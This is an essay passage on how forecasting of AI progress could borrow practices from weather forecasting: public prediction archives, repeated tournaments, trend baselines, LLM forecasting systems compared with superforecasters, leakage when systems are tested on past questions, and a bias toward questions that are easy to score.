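Keeping a public archive of forecasts is the easiest of the weather service's habits to copy. The State of AI Report keeps one, with a verdict and a justification for each prediction. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The archive is unusually candid, but its predictions have no probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured. A 48% hit rate would be excellent calibration if every prediction had been given a 50% chance, but very poor if the stated chance had been 90%.

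A better model comes from political forecasting. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the probabilities given by experts, the forecasting public and three AI systems side by side. Readers can see the AI systems' reasons and check which questions have resolved and which changed after the forecasts were made. A similar archive for AI progress would let anyone compare these groups' forecasts of the same events.

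The questions should also repeat. Surveys of AI progress have mostly covered different things each time, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters have improved. Every quarter, forecasters could predict the best time horizon, the largest companies' revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI, using the same definitions and looking the same distance ahead each time. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on intermediate milestones, and want independent researchers to compare the predictions of influential models of AI progress with what happens.

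Regular forecasting tournaments already exist for general questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a $50,000 tournament for AI systems that make forecasts, which repeats every four months, and a $1,000 one that runs every two weeks. Professional human forecasters answer some of the same questions. Organisers could run a version with questions only about AI, though two weeks is too short to settle most of what people want to know about it.

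Forecasters also need a baseline, and past trends are the obvious substitute for a climate record. For a test score *s*, one simple rule is to extend the trend in

ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)]

which never takes the forecast above 100%. The best FrontierMath score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. A year earlier it had been 2% just before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% just after. Extending the rise from 24% by another nine months gives a forecast of 55% for September 2026. Extending the rise from 2% gives about 90%. The best score was in fact 94%.

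Anyone who chose the baseline afterwards could therefore make the same forecaster look very good or useless. Organisers should publish the baseline rule and its starting date with the question, and might do best to publish two or three rules.

Forecasters can get some feedback before outcomes are known. The computer scientist Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI. One was how many human competitors the best system would beat in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. Murphy and Winkler similarly caught the St. Louis forecasters' error by noticing that the forecasts contradicted one another. This kind of check can show that a group is overconfident, but not which members are right.

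Incentives are harder to copy. Weather forecasters can't change the weather to fit a forecast, but an AI company that forecasts its own progress can affect the result by speeding up a release or changing how it rates its products. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. Prizes should also depend on average scores over several years, since a prize for winning one contest encourages forecasters to gamble.

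### AI systems as guidance

Rain forecasters start from tested guidance. Forecasters of AI could soon do the same, because language models have become good at forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news separately, and each gives a probability. Another copy looks for their disagreements, searches further and produces a final probability.

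A last step corrects a regular error, much as MOS does for weather models. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, for example by saying 60% when the right answer is 85%. In its simplest form the correction is

corrected log odds = *a* × original log odds

where the developers estimate *a* from past questions. If *a* is 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and one of 80% becomes 94%.

These systems have improved quickly. On questions from the second half of 2024, Lu found that the best models were still significantly worse than expert forecasters, and expected them to match the experts before May 2027 if they kept improving at a steady rate. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still outperformed the best model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's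 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The institute had to use statistics to compare those forecasts with newer ones by AI systems on different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound and the institute itself acknowledges the problem.

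Metaculus avoids it by paying ten professionals to forecast each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best AI systems against them:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
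| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the AI team and the professionals gave to what happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. Chance could easily explain the last two gaps. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so anyone using AI systems as guidance should choose them by their records.

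It is less clear how much these systems add to what the public already knows. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the current market price for some questions and could copy it. Dominus (2026), in a forum post, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the site, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price. Alur and colleagues also found that their system was slightly less accurate than the prices in busy markets. But the average of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the system contributed something, just as a slightly inferior weather forecast can improve an average.

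Paleka and colleagues propose scoring AI systems by how much they improve on the human crowd. Snellman similarly ranked weather offices each week by how much they improved on MOS. Forecasters of AI could also repeat the Great Falls and Seattle experiment by writing down one probability before they see an AI system's answer and another afterwards. Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether the AI system's answer helps and whether people give it the right weight.

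### Where the guidance is weakest

Forecasters with a good general record may not do as well on AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says he thinks that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI every year. He reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. One miss at 5% would prove little by itself, but it would fit a long series of errors in the same direction.

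Developers could try to correct that bias as they correct hedging, but they would have less data. Hedging affects questions on every subject, so they can estimate it from thousands of outcomes. They would have to base a correction for AI progress on a few partly independent outcomes, and it would go wrong if progress slowed.

Testing on past questions, which gives MOS its accuracy, is also risky with language models. A language model may have access to reports of the outcome, while a weather model has no access to the weather it forecasts. Restricting the language model's searches to old pages doesn't fully solve this. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020, and got pages about American politics, which would have had little to do with January 6 before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some past questions also reveal their own answers. If a question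 about whether something will happen before 2036 already has a final answer, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set had this fault.

Developers therefore have to wait for new outcomes, much like human forecasters. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning systems, who found it hard to know how well their systems were doing. They often tested changes piecemeal and added complications that didn't help. By the time a system has a long record, its builder may have replaced the language model inside it.

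The guidance has no relevant record on catastrophe. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difficulty with a harmless long-range question, whether colds will become half as common in the United States by 2040. Two AI systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring only if they did not share a mistake, and nobody can check that until 2040.

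Researchers may be able to test some of the necessary skills in other ways. Questions about catastrophe are often conditional, asking how a policy would change the risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a computer strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. This gives them as many outcomes as they want and lets them measure cause and effect directly. But a system that does well in the game shows only that it understands conditional questions, and it could still be wrong about AI.

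### The pull of easily scored questions

Routine scoring could make forecasters focus on questions that are easy to score. Alur and colleagues complain that existing tests include questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which they consider irrelevant to policy or the economy. Good Judgment makes the same complaint about a question on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half of which came from a single database of armed conflicts and only 4% of which concerned science and technology.

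The scores can make this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test of 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. Someone who forecasts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions gets a Brier score of 0.125. Someone who is moderately good at the 50% questions but knows nothing about the rare events gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. A research group that hired by average score would pass over the person who could foresee rare events.

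Organisers can fix part of this problem by calculating a separate skill score for each kind of question, just as the Weather Service doesn't average its scores for tornado warnings with those for rain forecasts. It is harder to make up for important questions that nobody asks. A government may care most about whether a company could lose control of its systems, or whether a new safety rule would work. Sarma and colleagues note that an official learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless it comes with an estimate of how a decision would change that chance.

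In experiments on calibration training, what people learned on one kind of question often didn't help with another. This gives only weak support to the argument that routine scoring on easy questions teaches people to use probabilities. A forecaster with a good record of predicting AI benchmark scores may still be badly calibrated about accidents or laws. Questions about smaller incidents that might precede a catastrophe would be more relevant to forecasting one, but they resolve less often.

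Good Judgment suggests taking topics from people who have decisions to make and publishing the forecasts on an open dashboard. Organisers could do both before checking which questions are easy to resolve, then score the ones that resolve and leave the others on the page, marked as unscored. Readers could then see how much of what they wanted to know had not been scored.
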